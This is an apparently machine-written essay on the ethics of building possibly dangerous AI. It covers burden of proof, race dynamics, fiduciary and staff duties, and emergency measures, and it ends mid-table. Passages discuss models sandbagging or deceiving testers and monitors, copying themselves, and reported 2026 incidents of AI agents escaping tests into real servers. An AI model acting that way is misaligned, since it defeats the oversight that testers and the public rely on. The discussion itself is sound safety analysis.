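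People who agree to be "conservative" about a danger may still disagree about what that means. When Szilard urged Fermi to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret, Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Ord finds the same confusion in discussions of AI, where researchers who build AI systems call it conservative to assume slow progress and safety researchers call it conservative to assume that progress may be fast.

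### Should developers prove safety, or critics prove danger?

In 2023, Aaronson argued that the burden of proof should fall on AI's critics. A hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT, and he knew of no deaths it had caused. He suggested that curiosity should outweigh fear until AI did at least a tiny fraction of the harm we accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He added that nobody gave earlier inventors permission to release the printing press or electricity. He feared that the public would stop listening to experts if they called every rude or mistaken answer a dangerous failure, and that a government might have to enforce a ban on AI harshly, as in the war on drugs.

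The burden of proving safety could also become impossible for developers to meet. No one can prove that a complicated system will never do something terrible, and a determined opponent can always ask for another test. Aaronson saw this in the regulation of nuclear power, where critics seemed to think that any reactor cheap enough to compete was not safe enough.

These are good reasons not to demand certainty or treat every chatbot as a threat to humanity. But waiting for evidence of actual harm works only when the harm comes gradually, as with traffic accidents. An AI catastrophe might come without early warning, and after an extinction it would be too late to use the evidence.

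Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before a release, that the risk is small. They create the danger, profit from the product, and know more about the system than anyone else. If critics had to prove danger instead, a company could protect itself by running no tests, because it would then have no alarming results to publish. Critics can hardly produce the evidence themselves if they can't examine the system.

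Allowing a system that kills everyone is also a much worse mistake than holding back a safe one, because a regulator can't correct it afterwards. Holding back a safe system deprives people of its benefits for a time, and some may die as a result, but the regulator can still reverse that decision.

Aaronson later acknowledged a related mistake of his own. In 2009, he had said that human-level AI might take thousands of years. He thought he was merely being uncertain, but he came to see that he had asked for proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, and not from those who expected things to stay much the same. He was writing about forecasts rather than companies' duties, but a developer makes a similar mistake if it treats a lack of evidence that its system is dangerous as evidence that the system is safe.

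The fairest arrangement divides the burden of proof. Critics should first have to identify a credible way that a particular kind of system could cause a catastrophe. The developer should then have to show that the risk is below a limit set in advance by someone else. Under this rule, the developer of an ordinary translation program would not have to prove it safe. Critics could not keep raising the standard, and a system that might be able to escape human control would require strong evidence of safety.

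### What developers can show

The leading companies have published frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's, from December 2023, and notes that Anthropic and Google have similar ones. OpenAI would test each model for dangerous abilities in four areas:

- cybersecurity, such as breaking into protected computer systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
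- persuasion, which a model might use to get people to act for it
- autonomy, including the ability to copy itself elsewhere or do AI research

OpenAI would rate the risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, and the highest rating would become the model's overall rating. The company's own rules would then determine whether it could release the model.

These ratings describe what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. A "medium" rating therefore can't show that a model meets Aaronson's limit of 2%, Compton's three in a million or any other limit on probability. The company also writes the rules and can change them.

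The most convincing argument a developer can offer for safety is that its system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. The 2026 International AI Safety Report supported this argument for the systems of the time, judging that they could not make humanity lose control. But the argument becomes weaker as systems become more capable. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 said that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström compares this to the report on igniting the atmosphere, and in both cases the developers went ahead.

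Once a system is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer has to show that it won't use its abilities to do harm. In 2025, Häggström identified three problems with relying on tests for this:

- Testers can try only a small fraction of the situations a model will meet. People kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release.
- A model might recognize a test and behave well, or hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. The results can be trusted only if the model isn't deceiving its testers, but that is part of what they are trying to find out.
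- The testers have to run the model before they know whether it is safe. If it is very good at manipulating people, they may be the first people it manipulates.

When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it listed sandbagging as something to study further but did not yet include it in the required tests. Häggström considers this close to an admission that the tests don't work. That is too harsh, because a test can still reveal that a system is dangerous. A model that helps a tester design a weapon has failed, even if it is hiding other abilities. Passing is much weaker evidence of safety, particularly if the model might recognize that it is being tested.

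A company can also monitor a system while it works and shut it down at the first sign of trouble. Monitoring may catch behaviour the testers never thought of, but a system that can deceive testers may be able to deceive a monitor too. Shutting the system down also won't help much if it has already copied itself elsewhere.

Some people inside the companies admit they can't yet show that much more powerful systems would be safe. In September 2026, Hubinger said that Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build superintelligence, did not yet have a plan for aligning it. A company in that position may be able to show that its current system is too weak to take control, but it can't meet the burden of proof for a superintelligence.

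### A legal duty to act under uncertainty

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They claim that the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, has become a general principle of international law and covers threats to humanity's existence. They also claim that the human right to life requires states to protect people from threats to their lives as well as not to kill them. Together, these claims imply that a state may not wait for scientists to agree on the probability of extinction before it acts.

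Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about the probability, and their argument requires only that the risk be above zero and the possible harm enormous. Taken literally, that standard would require states to regulate almost anything, so the duty needs a minimum level of evidence, just as the moral principle does. Druzin and colleagues also acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle, so it is uncertain whether a court would accept their conclusion.

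The duty would bind states rather than companies, and it would let governments choose the means. Its proponents complain that existing rules mostly address narrower problems such as privacy, fraud and consumer safety. A government that took the duty seriously could prohibit the release of the most capable systems until their developers had shown independent examiners that the risk of extinction was below a published limit. The government would not have to calculate that risk itself.

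## The argument that a careful developer should build it anyway

Some developers believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, and some of their staff admit that they can't yet show it would be safe. They build it anyway, because they expect somebody less careful to do so if they don't. Step by step, the argument is as follows:

1. Somebody will build extremely powerful AI soon, whatever any one company does.
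2. The danger depends on how the builders go about it, and some builders are more careful than others.
3. A careful company among the leaders therefore makes a catastrophe less likely than it would be if that company stayed out.
4. People ought to do what makes human extinction less likely.
5. So a careful company ought to build powerful AI and stay near the front.

If this is right, the danger of extinction is a reason for careful people to build the systems that might cause it.

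In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable". If one company did not build the technology, he wrote, "others will do so nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy since its founding as a "middle way" between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast. The company would show that a careful developer can also make money, so that its rivals would have to compete on safety in what Amodei calls a "race to the top".

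Earlier founders reasoned similarly. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015. In 2021, Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which has presented itself ever since as the more safety-minded company, according to Newsday's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause, and announced xAI four months later.

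These founders may have been right to distrust the companies that already existed. But in 2015 the worry was that one company would race ahead, and now at least four are racing. The same argument gives the next careful person just as good a reason to start another.

### Would others build it just as soon?

The claim that somebody will eventually build powerful AI is much easier to defend than the claim that they will build it just as soon if a careful developer holds back. Even a short delay may matter a lot. Suppose a company's withdrawal would delay superintelligence by six months, and safety research lowers a 20% risk of extinction by a tenth each year. The delay would then cut the risk by about one percentage point, which means about 80 million fewer expected deaths.

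The prediction is also one that a few companies are making about one another. If each of four companies keeps building because it expects the other three to continue, each is right about the others, but all four could stop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable. He thinks new technologies follow the money, and that regulation can change where the money is.

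On 12 September, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed slower development within nine hours. The change in Amodei's own position was modest, since his January essay already allowed for a "slight moderation" and his September one said progress would still seem fast. Slower development is also easier to endorse than to put into practice, as ABC News notes in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But the speed of the response suggests that a company can influence its rivals' behaviour.

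Authoritarian governments are a harder problem, because an American company can't bargain with them and nobody has a good way to check what they are doing. Amodei suggests denying them advanced chips and chipmaking machines. He thinks this could hold them back for a few years at most, giving democracies time to build more carefully. If he is right, the threat from autocracies is a reason to stay ahead of them, but not for Anthropic and OpenAI to race each other. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said in an interview that the companies' fear of each other and of China sometimes seemed excessive and helped to justify pushing ahead (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*).

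### Does a careful company lower the risk?

Suppose one company is trying to build superintelligence, and its system would have a 30% chance of killing everyone. A more careful company, whose system would have a 10% chance of doing so, is deciding whether to compete. If it does, each company is equally likely to finish first, and the first system determines what happens to everyone.

If neither company changes speed, the careful company's presence lowers the risk to 20%, the average of 10% and 30%. But the rival may hurry because it now has competition, and the careful company may hurry to keep up. If the rush leaves less time for safety work and adds 15 percentage points to each system's risk, the overall risk rises to 35%.

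| | Careful company stays out | It competes and nobody speeds up | It competes and both speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if the careful company finishes first | – | 10% | 25% |
| Risk if the rival finishes first | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Overall risk of extinction | 30% | 20% | 35% |

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the careful company finishes first, *a* the risk from its system, *b* the risk from the rival's, and *r* the extra risk that the rush adds to both. Competing lowers the danger only if

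*r* < *p*(*b* − *a*).

With these figures, the limit is 0.5 × 20, or 10 percentage points. If the careful company has underestimated its system's risk and the true figure is 25%, the limit falls to 2.5 points, and even a slight rush makes competing a mistake.

On the same figures, the careful company may have a reason to stay in the race once it has joined. If it quits and the rival keeps up its new speed, the risk rises from 35% to 45%. So a company can be wrong to enter a race and still have good reason not to leave it, although it is then citing a danger it helped to create. If the rival slowed to its old speed once it had no competitor, the risk would return to 30% and quitting would be right.

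Nobody has measured *r*, and the evidence about real companies is mixed. In September, Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to examine its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). If both companies keep their word, this is an example of a race to the top.

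But during the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems, so Anthropic had that kind of accident despite its reputation for care. Karpf also points out that Anthropic is now winning the race and has told investors to expect a market worth $30 trillion. A company in that position sets the pace for everyone else. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

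Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on what builders do, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. With many companies able to build powerful AI, how they build it matters as well as whether they do. This is a good reason to think *a* and *b* can differ. But a company's effect on its rivals' speed is also part of how it builds, and even the most careful available method might leave too high a risk.

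A company also has to judge its own carefulness, and hardly any founder thinks his company is the reckless one. Häggström suspects Amodei of motivated reasoning, driven more by glory and ambition than by money, but this is a guess. His better complaint is that Amodei dismisses some of the gloomier arguments about AI by saying that people who don't build these systems every day misjudge how they behave. Häggström says that if Amodei's experience gives him reasons for optimism, he owes the rest of us those reasons.

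### Can safety work make things worse?

Even a company that is truly careful might increase the danger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so that she may die instead of breaking a few bones. You shouldn't give it to her. Cappelen and his colleagues argue that safety measures for AI might work like the chalk:

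1. AI will sooner or later fail badly, for instance in an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures put off the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. If we expect an act to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we should not make AI safer. They offer this as a puzzle. Hardly anyone will believe the conclusion, but the argument appears sound and they find it surprisingly hard to refute.

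An optimist might argue that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, and so prevent catastrophe. Cappelen and his colleagues reply that every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people or equipment, and that destruction, unlike near-perfect safety, doesn't require precision. If engineers use AI to improve the safeguards, safety might keep pace with the danger for a while, but a chance lapse would do more damage the later it came. Cappelen and his colleagues think the same problems limit attempts to reduce the harm from a failure, and any deaths would be irreversible.

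Suppose that without safeguards AI would fail next year and kill 10,000 people, while with safeguards it might fail in ten years and kill eight billion. The safeguards would save lives in expectation only if they brought the chance of the later disaster below 1 in 800,000.

This calculation assumes that people would stop building dangerous systems after the smaller disaster. If they carried on, they would face the later disaster as well, and leaving out the safeguards would only have added 10,000 victims. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it means the first attack will be on the town, but you should obviously still save it. They answer that AI is less predictable than this case, because an early disaster might lead people to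 prevent a later one.

The argument therefore depends on how people would react to an early disaster. The accidents of summer 2026 killed nobody, but OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests afterwards, and by September their leaders were asking for slower progress. So people may learn something from small failures, though development continued.

The chalk is also dangerous only if the climber keeps going up. If she stayed below six feet, it would make her safer. A developer can likewise add safeguards to a system without making it more powerful, and then the safeguards don't postpone failure to a more dangerous stage. The argument is really an objection to treating each success in safety as permission to build something stronger. Cappelen and his colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from the argument.

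A developer also must not leave out safeguards in the hope of a useful accident, because that would sacrifice the victims to teach everyone else a lesson. Cappelen and his colleagues think it "a bit desperate" to escape their argument by rejecting its fourth step, but anyone who believes that people have rights already denies that this step holds as a general rule.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

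A hired killer can't excuse a murder by pointing out that his client had a second killer ready and the victim would have died anyway. Developers who make the safer-hands argument claim more than the killer does, since they say everyone is less likely to die because they are the ones building AI.

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will push the research along faster. A utilitarian will probably tell George to accept. Williams thought utilitarians reach this answer too easily, because they ignore that George himself would be developing the weapons, against his own convictions.

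George might still be justified in accepting the job if he slowed the work down. But if he had to work as fast as the other man to keep the job, he would lose that justification. This is a serious difficulty for a developer, because staying near the front means moving about as fast as its competitors.

Replaceability also can't excuse everyone at once. Suppose five companies together cause human extinction, and any four of them would have done so without the fifth. If each could excuse itself by pointing to the others, nobody would be responsible for the deaths of eight billion people. A more reasonable view is that each shares responsibility for what they did together, as each member of a firing squad does even if the other bullets would have killed the victim.

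The effect on the risk still matters. If a careful company's presence lowered everyone's risk from 30% to 20%, everyone would have reason to want it there, and a contractualist would find it hard to say who could reasonably object. But the company would have to show that the figures were roughly right and that it was taking no more risk than it needed to. A company that merely finishes first with a system as dangerous as its rival's can't use this defence.

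### What a developer who makes the argument must do

A company that justifies building AI on the grounds that others won't stop must be willing to stop if the others are. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to race or slow down. If each would race even when the other slowed down, because it cares more about winning than about safety, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If each would prefer that both slowed down, and races only for fear of falling behind, they are in an assurance game, and they lack a good reason to trust each other. Developers who say their rivals force them to build are claiming to be in an assurance game.

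Developers who make this argument can show that they mean it by promising publicly to stop if others do. To make the promise useful, a company would need to specify what work it would halt, which rivals would have to halt too, and how outsiders could check. OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter. If a careful project with good values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of "close", but it left OpenAI to judge whether the rival was careful enough.

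A law that slowed every company equally would give each one the assurance it says it lacks, that its rivals would slow down too. A company that relies on the argument should therefore support such a law. If it lobbies against one, it can't keep blaming its rivals for the race. It may oppose a particular bill that would do more harm than good, but it should then say what it would accept. Amodei has argued for limited regulation and controls on chip exports, and in November he proposed principles for legislation.

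The public also needs the facts the argument depends on, and the companies hold most of them. They know how capable their unreleased systems are, what has gone wrong in testing and whether they have a plan for what comes next. Amodei wrote that the people who know AI best must start by being honest about the danger. Hubinger did well by that standard when he said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one (full statement in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A company that told investors about its market but didn't disclose that it had no plan would be asking people to accept the safer-hands argument on trust.

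Antitrust law is one obstacle to stopping together, as the events of September showed. Amodei wrote that the companies would need a waiver from American antitrust law to coordinate their pace, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI) under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrict competition. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI down, and they cite both men's remarks among other public statements, as Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The consumers allege harm to people who pay for the companies' products, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

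The consumers' suspicion is reasonable in general, because customers usually lose when leading sellers agree to offer less, and safety would be a convenient excuse. But a chatbot that improves more slowly is a small loss compared with a serious risk of death, which the subscribers share with everyone else. The lawsuit doesn't remove the duty to slow down either. A company can still slow down by itself, and it can ask lawmakers for a rule that applies to all its competitors, without any private agreement.

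Karpf objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but thinks that people who take it seriously should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. His objection means that voluntary restraint can't be all that companies owe, since the company leading the race would still decide how much danger everyone else has to live with. It doesn't show that companies should refuse to slow down voluntarily.

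### Do developers have a fiduciary duty?

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has taken on the task of acting for another person and must put that person's interests before his own. If developers were humanity's fiduciaries, they could not treat safety as one business aim among several.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers can have fiduciary duties to their users. Developers control how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users can't check any of this, and they come to rely on the assistant as they confide in it over months. These facts alone don't make someone a fiduciary, since employers also have power over people who depend on them. On Lange's account, the developer becomes one because it has also undertaken to act for the user, by designing an assistant that presents itself as attentive to the user's interests.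 The developer then owes the user loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and can breach these duties even if the user comes to no harm.

The account fits a person who has confided in a chatbot for a year much better than it fits humanity. A farmer who has never used AI is even more vulnerable to a dangerous system than a subscriber, but he has not relied on any company's assistant, and no company has designed one to look after him. Lange limits his argument to developers and users and takes no position on whether developers owe similar duties to society. He also leaves open what a developer should do when users' interests conflict. Such conflicts would be much worse if everyone were a beneficiary, because a dying patient may want superintelligence soon, while a healthy child may be better off waiting.

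A company could still take on a wider duty by announcing it. OpenAI's charter says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". If people may hold the company to those words, the most useful consequence is the fiduciary rule that someone whose loyalties conflict must eliminate the conflict, neutralize it or give up the role. A trustee who stood to gain millions by gambling with an orphan's inheritance could not satisfy a court by saying he had considered the decision carefully. Executives who would become much richer by releasing a system should likewise not decide whether it is safe enough.

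But the duty not to endanger people recklessly already protects the farmer, whether or not any company has promised him anything. He would have a complaint against a careless developer even if it had declared that it worked only for its shareholders. Fiduciary duty therefore adds to what developers owe their users, and to what they owe everyone if they have promised everyone that duty, but it can't be the basic reason not to risk human extinction.

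### What staff owe

An engineer can't make her company's systems safe by herself, but she can decide whether her own work adds to the danger, refuse particular tasks, and tell others what she has seen. Her employer can't do these things for her, and she is still responsible for them even if the company has a good policy.

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining research, which makes models more capable. According to Stanciuc, he said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers who saw the danger carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. Hubinger agreed with his warning but stayed in the industry, which Coxon left.

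The two men do different work, so both could be right. A pretraining researcher who leaves may slightly delay the company's next model, while losing an alignment researcher may make that model less safe. But an alignment researcher's presence also reassures the public, so he has a particular duty to speak up if the work isn't succeeding. Hubinger did so, although he also said that Anthropic was "trying its best" (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*).

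A large company can probably replace one researcher fairly quickly, but it can't replace his testimony, which carries more weight when he has nothing to gain. Coxon told Mills that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so criticizing that company was also against his interests. This is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show that he was right about the danger.

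Staff also owe their employer confidentiality. They have usually promised it, and a company can't protect its models from thieves if everyone publishes whatever seems important to them. But that promise doesn't oblige anyone to conceal a grave danger to other people. An engineer who finds that a car's brakes fail should normally tell her managers first, go outside the company if they ignore her, and reveal no more than she needs to. The same standards should also apply to an AI researcher. The possibility of extinction makes her duty to speak more urgent, because nobody would survive to hear a disclosure made afterwards.

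OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be to apply these standards. On 9 October 2026, the company said it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

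The researchers dispute this, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. They also feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly.

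Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule while trying to make AI safer, or the company may have used the rule to remove people who were causing it trouble. Either way, a company that cites outside evaluators as proof of its care should tell staff in advance what they may share with those evaluators, and let someone independent settle disputes. Otherwise staff may say too little for fear of losing their jobs, and the evaluators' approval will be weaker evidence that the company is careful.

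Employees can also promise one another to stop work if a particular warning sign appears, such as a model repeatedly escaping from its tests. A company can replace one researcher much more easily than it can replace most of the people who know how to train its largest models. If enough of them made this promise, none would have to wonder whether leaving alone would make any difference.

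## Can the threat of extinction override other duties?

If a promise of confidentiality can give way to a duty to warn people about a deadly product, a danger to all of humanity might seem to justify breaking far more important rules. People have proposed or discussed all of the following in the name of survival, starting with the measures that conflict least with other duties:

1. Developers could disclose what they know about the danger, as Amodei urges, and test their systems and show before release that the risk is small, as Häggström asks.
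2. They could release new systems more slowly, an idea that Amodei and the biggest AI companies now endorse.
3. They could pause, as the open letter of 2023 asked. Amodei rejects the idea of stopping.
4. Governments could ban superintelligence by law. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement asking for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft treaty.
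5. Scientists could keep dangerous discoveries secret. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers this and thinks censorship is a stopgap at best.
6. People who want a ban could fake an AI accident. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, mention this possibility without recommending it.
7. Governments could watch everyone all the time. Bostrom describes such a system, although he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".
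8. One country could become powerful enough to impose safety on all the others. Bostrom says this would be enough in theory, leaving aside other objections to it.
9. States could break the usual rules or use force. Bostrom notes that his argument does not require the means to be fully legitimate, and the draft treaty would let its members go beyond sanctions to disrupt a forbidden project.

None of these writers suggests that companies or private citizens should break the law or use violence.

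Disclosure, delay and even a ban mainly restrict the people who create the danger. Deception, mass surveillance and force also harm people who have nothing to do with AI, so they need a much stronger justification.

### Duties that give way at a threshold

Consequentialists need no special theory of emergencies, because they already think it is right to lie if the lie would save humanity. The question is harder for people who think some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Someone who followed it strictly would refuse to torture one innocent person even to prevent extinction.

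Many philosophers find this fanatical and prefer threshold deontology. On this view, duties hold even when breaking them would do somewhat more good, but give way when the consequences of keeping them would be terrible enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the example of torturing an innocent person, which a threshold deontologist might forbid to save two lives but permit to save a thousand. Some threshold deontologists set one threshold for every duty. Others use a sliding scale, so it takes a much greater disaster to justify killing a bystander than breaking a promise to an outside evaluator.

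Thresholds can also apply to the freedom to put one's own projects first. A company may normally pursue profit even when its money would do more good elsewhere, but it may lose that freedom if a catastrophe would otherwise follow. So if a developer claims that the danger is grave enough to excuse a lie, it must also accept that the danger is grave enough to require giving up a profitable product.

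The main difficulty is where to put the threshold. It is hard to justify choosing a thousand lives rather than 900, and the encyclopedia describes an odd result of any exact number. If the threshold is a thousand, killing an innocent person to save 999 others is forbidden, but someone could put one more person in danger and then be allowed to kill the innocent person to save all thousand. A sliding scale may turn out to be a form of consequentialism, because it may give the same verdicts as a theory that adds up consequences and gives extra weight to harm the agent personally causes.

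When all of humanity is at stake, a threshold may hardly restrain anyone. Suppose the threshold is a thousand expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, any act that lowered the risk of extinction by one in eight million would reach it. If people also counted the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate, a reduction of one in ten trillion would be enough, and almost anyone could persuade themselves that their lie or theft had that much effect. Threshold deontologists can avoid this by applying the threshold only to disasters that are likely to happen and that the act is likely to prevent. But then the number of lives at stake is no longer enough by itself to override a duty, and they need to specify the other conditions.

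### Supreme emergency

The best-known argument that an extreme threat can override other duties comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who was writing about war. In 1940, Britain responded to the Nazi threat by deliberately bombing civilians in German cities, which the rules of war forbid. Walzer argues, with some hesitation, that this was justified because Britain faced a "supreme emergency". As Sandin explains in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (2008), Walzer requires that the danger be imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind", one that threatens a community's survival and its deepest values.

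Walzer thinks the rule against killing civilians still holds in a supreme emergency. Leaders who break it then do what they have to do, but they are still guilty of a wrong. His only limit is that they must not cause an even worse disaster, and his one example is the destruction of humanity.

This limit is a problem for developers who say they must build superintelligence before a dictatorship does. Losing a war to a dictatorship might well be a supreme emergency in Walzer's sense. But if their own system might kill everyone, they would be risking the one outcome Walzer names as worse than the end of a community.

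Other philosophers disagree about whether Walzer's exemption is too generous. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) defends it as a narrow exception, limited to attacks that a nation needs to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. Igor Primoratz calls the bombing of Germany "an utterly indefensible and unmitigated atrocity". If he is right, Walzer's leading example shows how easily people accept a terrible act once someone has called the situation an emergency.

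Sandin asks whether Walzer's doctrine can apply where there is no enemy. He imagines a new and deadly flu emerging among poor farmers who live close to their animals. The farmers know nothing about it, and there is no time to explain. The only way to save everyone else is to isolate the farmers by force, or to make them take drugs that sometimes kill. Sandin thinks the doctrine could be stretched to cover this case, but doubts anyone can defend it. One of his reasons is that it could allow a small community to save itself by a measure that killed far more people in total, as long as the victims were spread too thinly for any other community to be destroyed.

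That objection does not apply to extinction, because the community in danger includes everyone. AI researchers mean no harm, but unlike Sandin's farmers, many of them know about the danger and could do other work. Stopping them is therefore easier to justify than forcing drugs on the farmers.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom arrives at surveillance and world government through a different argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been one. They require several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If anyone could have built a bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, a few people would have used it, and cities could not have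 survived.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- States have no reliable way to solve the most serious global problems together.
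- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, people would need extremely effective policing, strong global governance, or both. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

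He also mentions locking people up when unreliable signs suggest more than a 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. At 1%, the police would imprison 99 innocent people for every real plotter.

Keeping a danger secret makes it hard to persuade others to avoid it. A physicist who discovered the easy bomb would want his colleagues to stop publishing. Few would listen unless he told them why, but telling them would spread the secret.

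Bostrom concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives people some reason to strengthen policing and global governance, in proportion to how likely it is to be true. He doesn't say whether they should do so, all things considered. He warns that even a surveillance system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for any government that wanted to use it. A blogger objects in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we may not have to assume technology will keep developing.

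Bostrom counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. If preventing such a disaster could justify the neck cameras, the argument for them doesn't depend on extinction. Superintelligence is also not yet as easy to build in secret as the bomb made of glass. Companies train the leading systems on thousands of expensive chips that inspectors can find, so for now governments can monitor data centres without watching everyone.

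### An international ban

The draft treaty tries to take advantage of this. Its authors, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They measure training runs by the number of arithmetical operations, and their rules are as follows:

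- Nobody may train a system with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as many.
- Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations requires approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- Researchers may not work on methods that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty impossible to verify.
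- Members put pressure on violators through diplomacy and sanctions first, and may then disrupt the forbidden work by other means.

People could go on using existing AI, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

The restriction on research, which looks like the most illiberal part of the plan, is meant partly to avoid more intrusive monitoring later. The number of operations needed to train a system to a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which the plan calls morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

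Walzer's conditions and the older rules for going to war suggest six tests for an emergency measure. The table applies them to this ban and to a fake AI accident, staged by a developer that sincerely fears extinction and wants to frighten governments into adopting such a ban.

| Test | An enforced international ban | A staged accident |
|---|---|---|
| Is the threat real and imminent? | Many experts think it is real, but nobody knows the date | The company relies on its own judgement |
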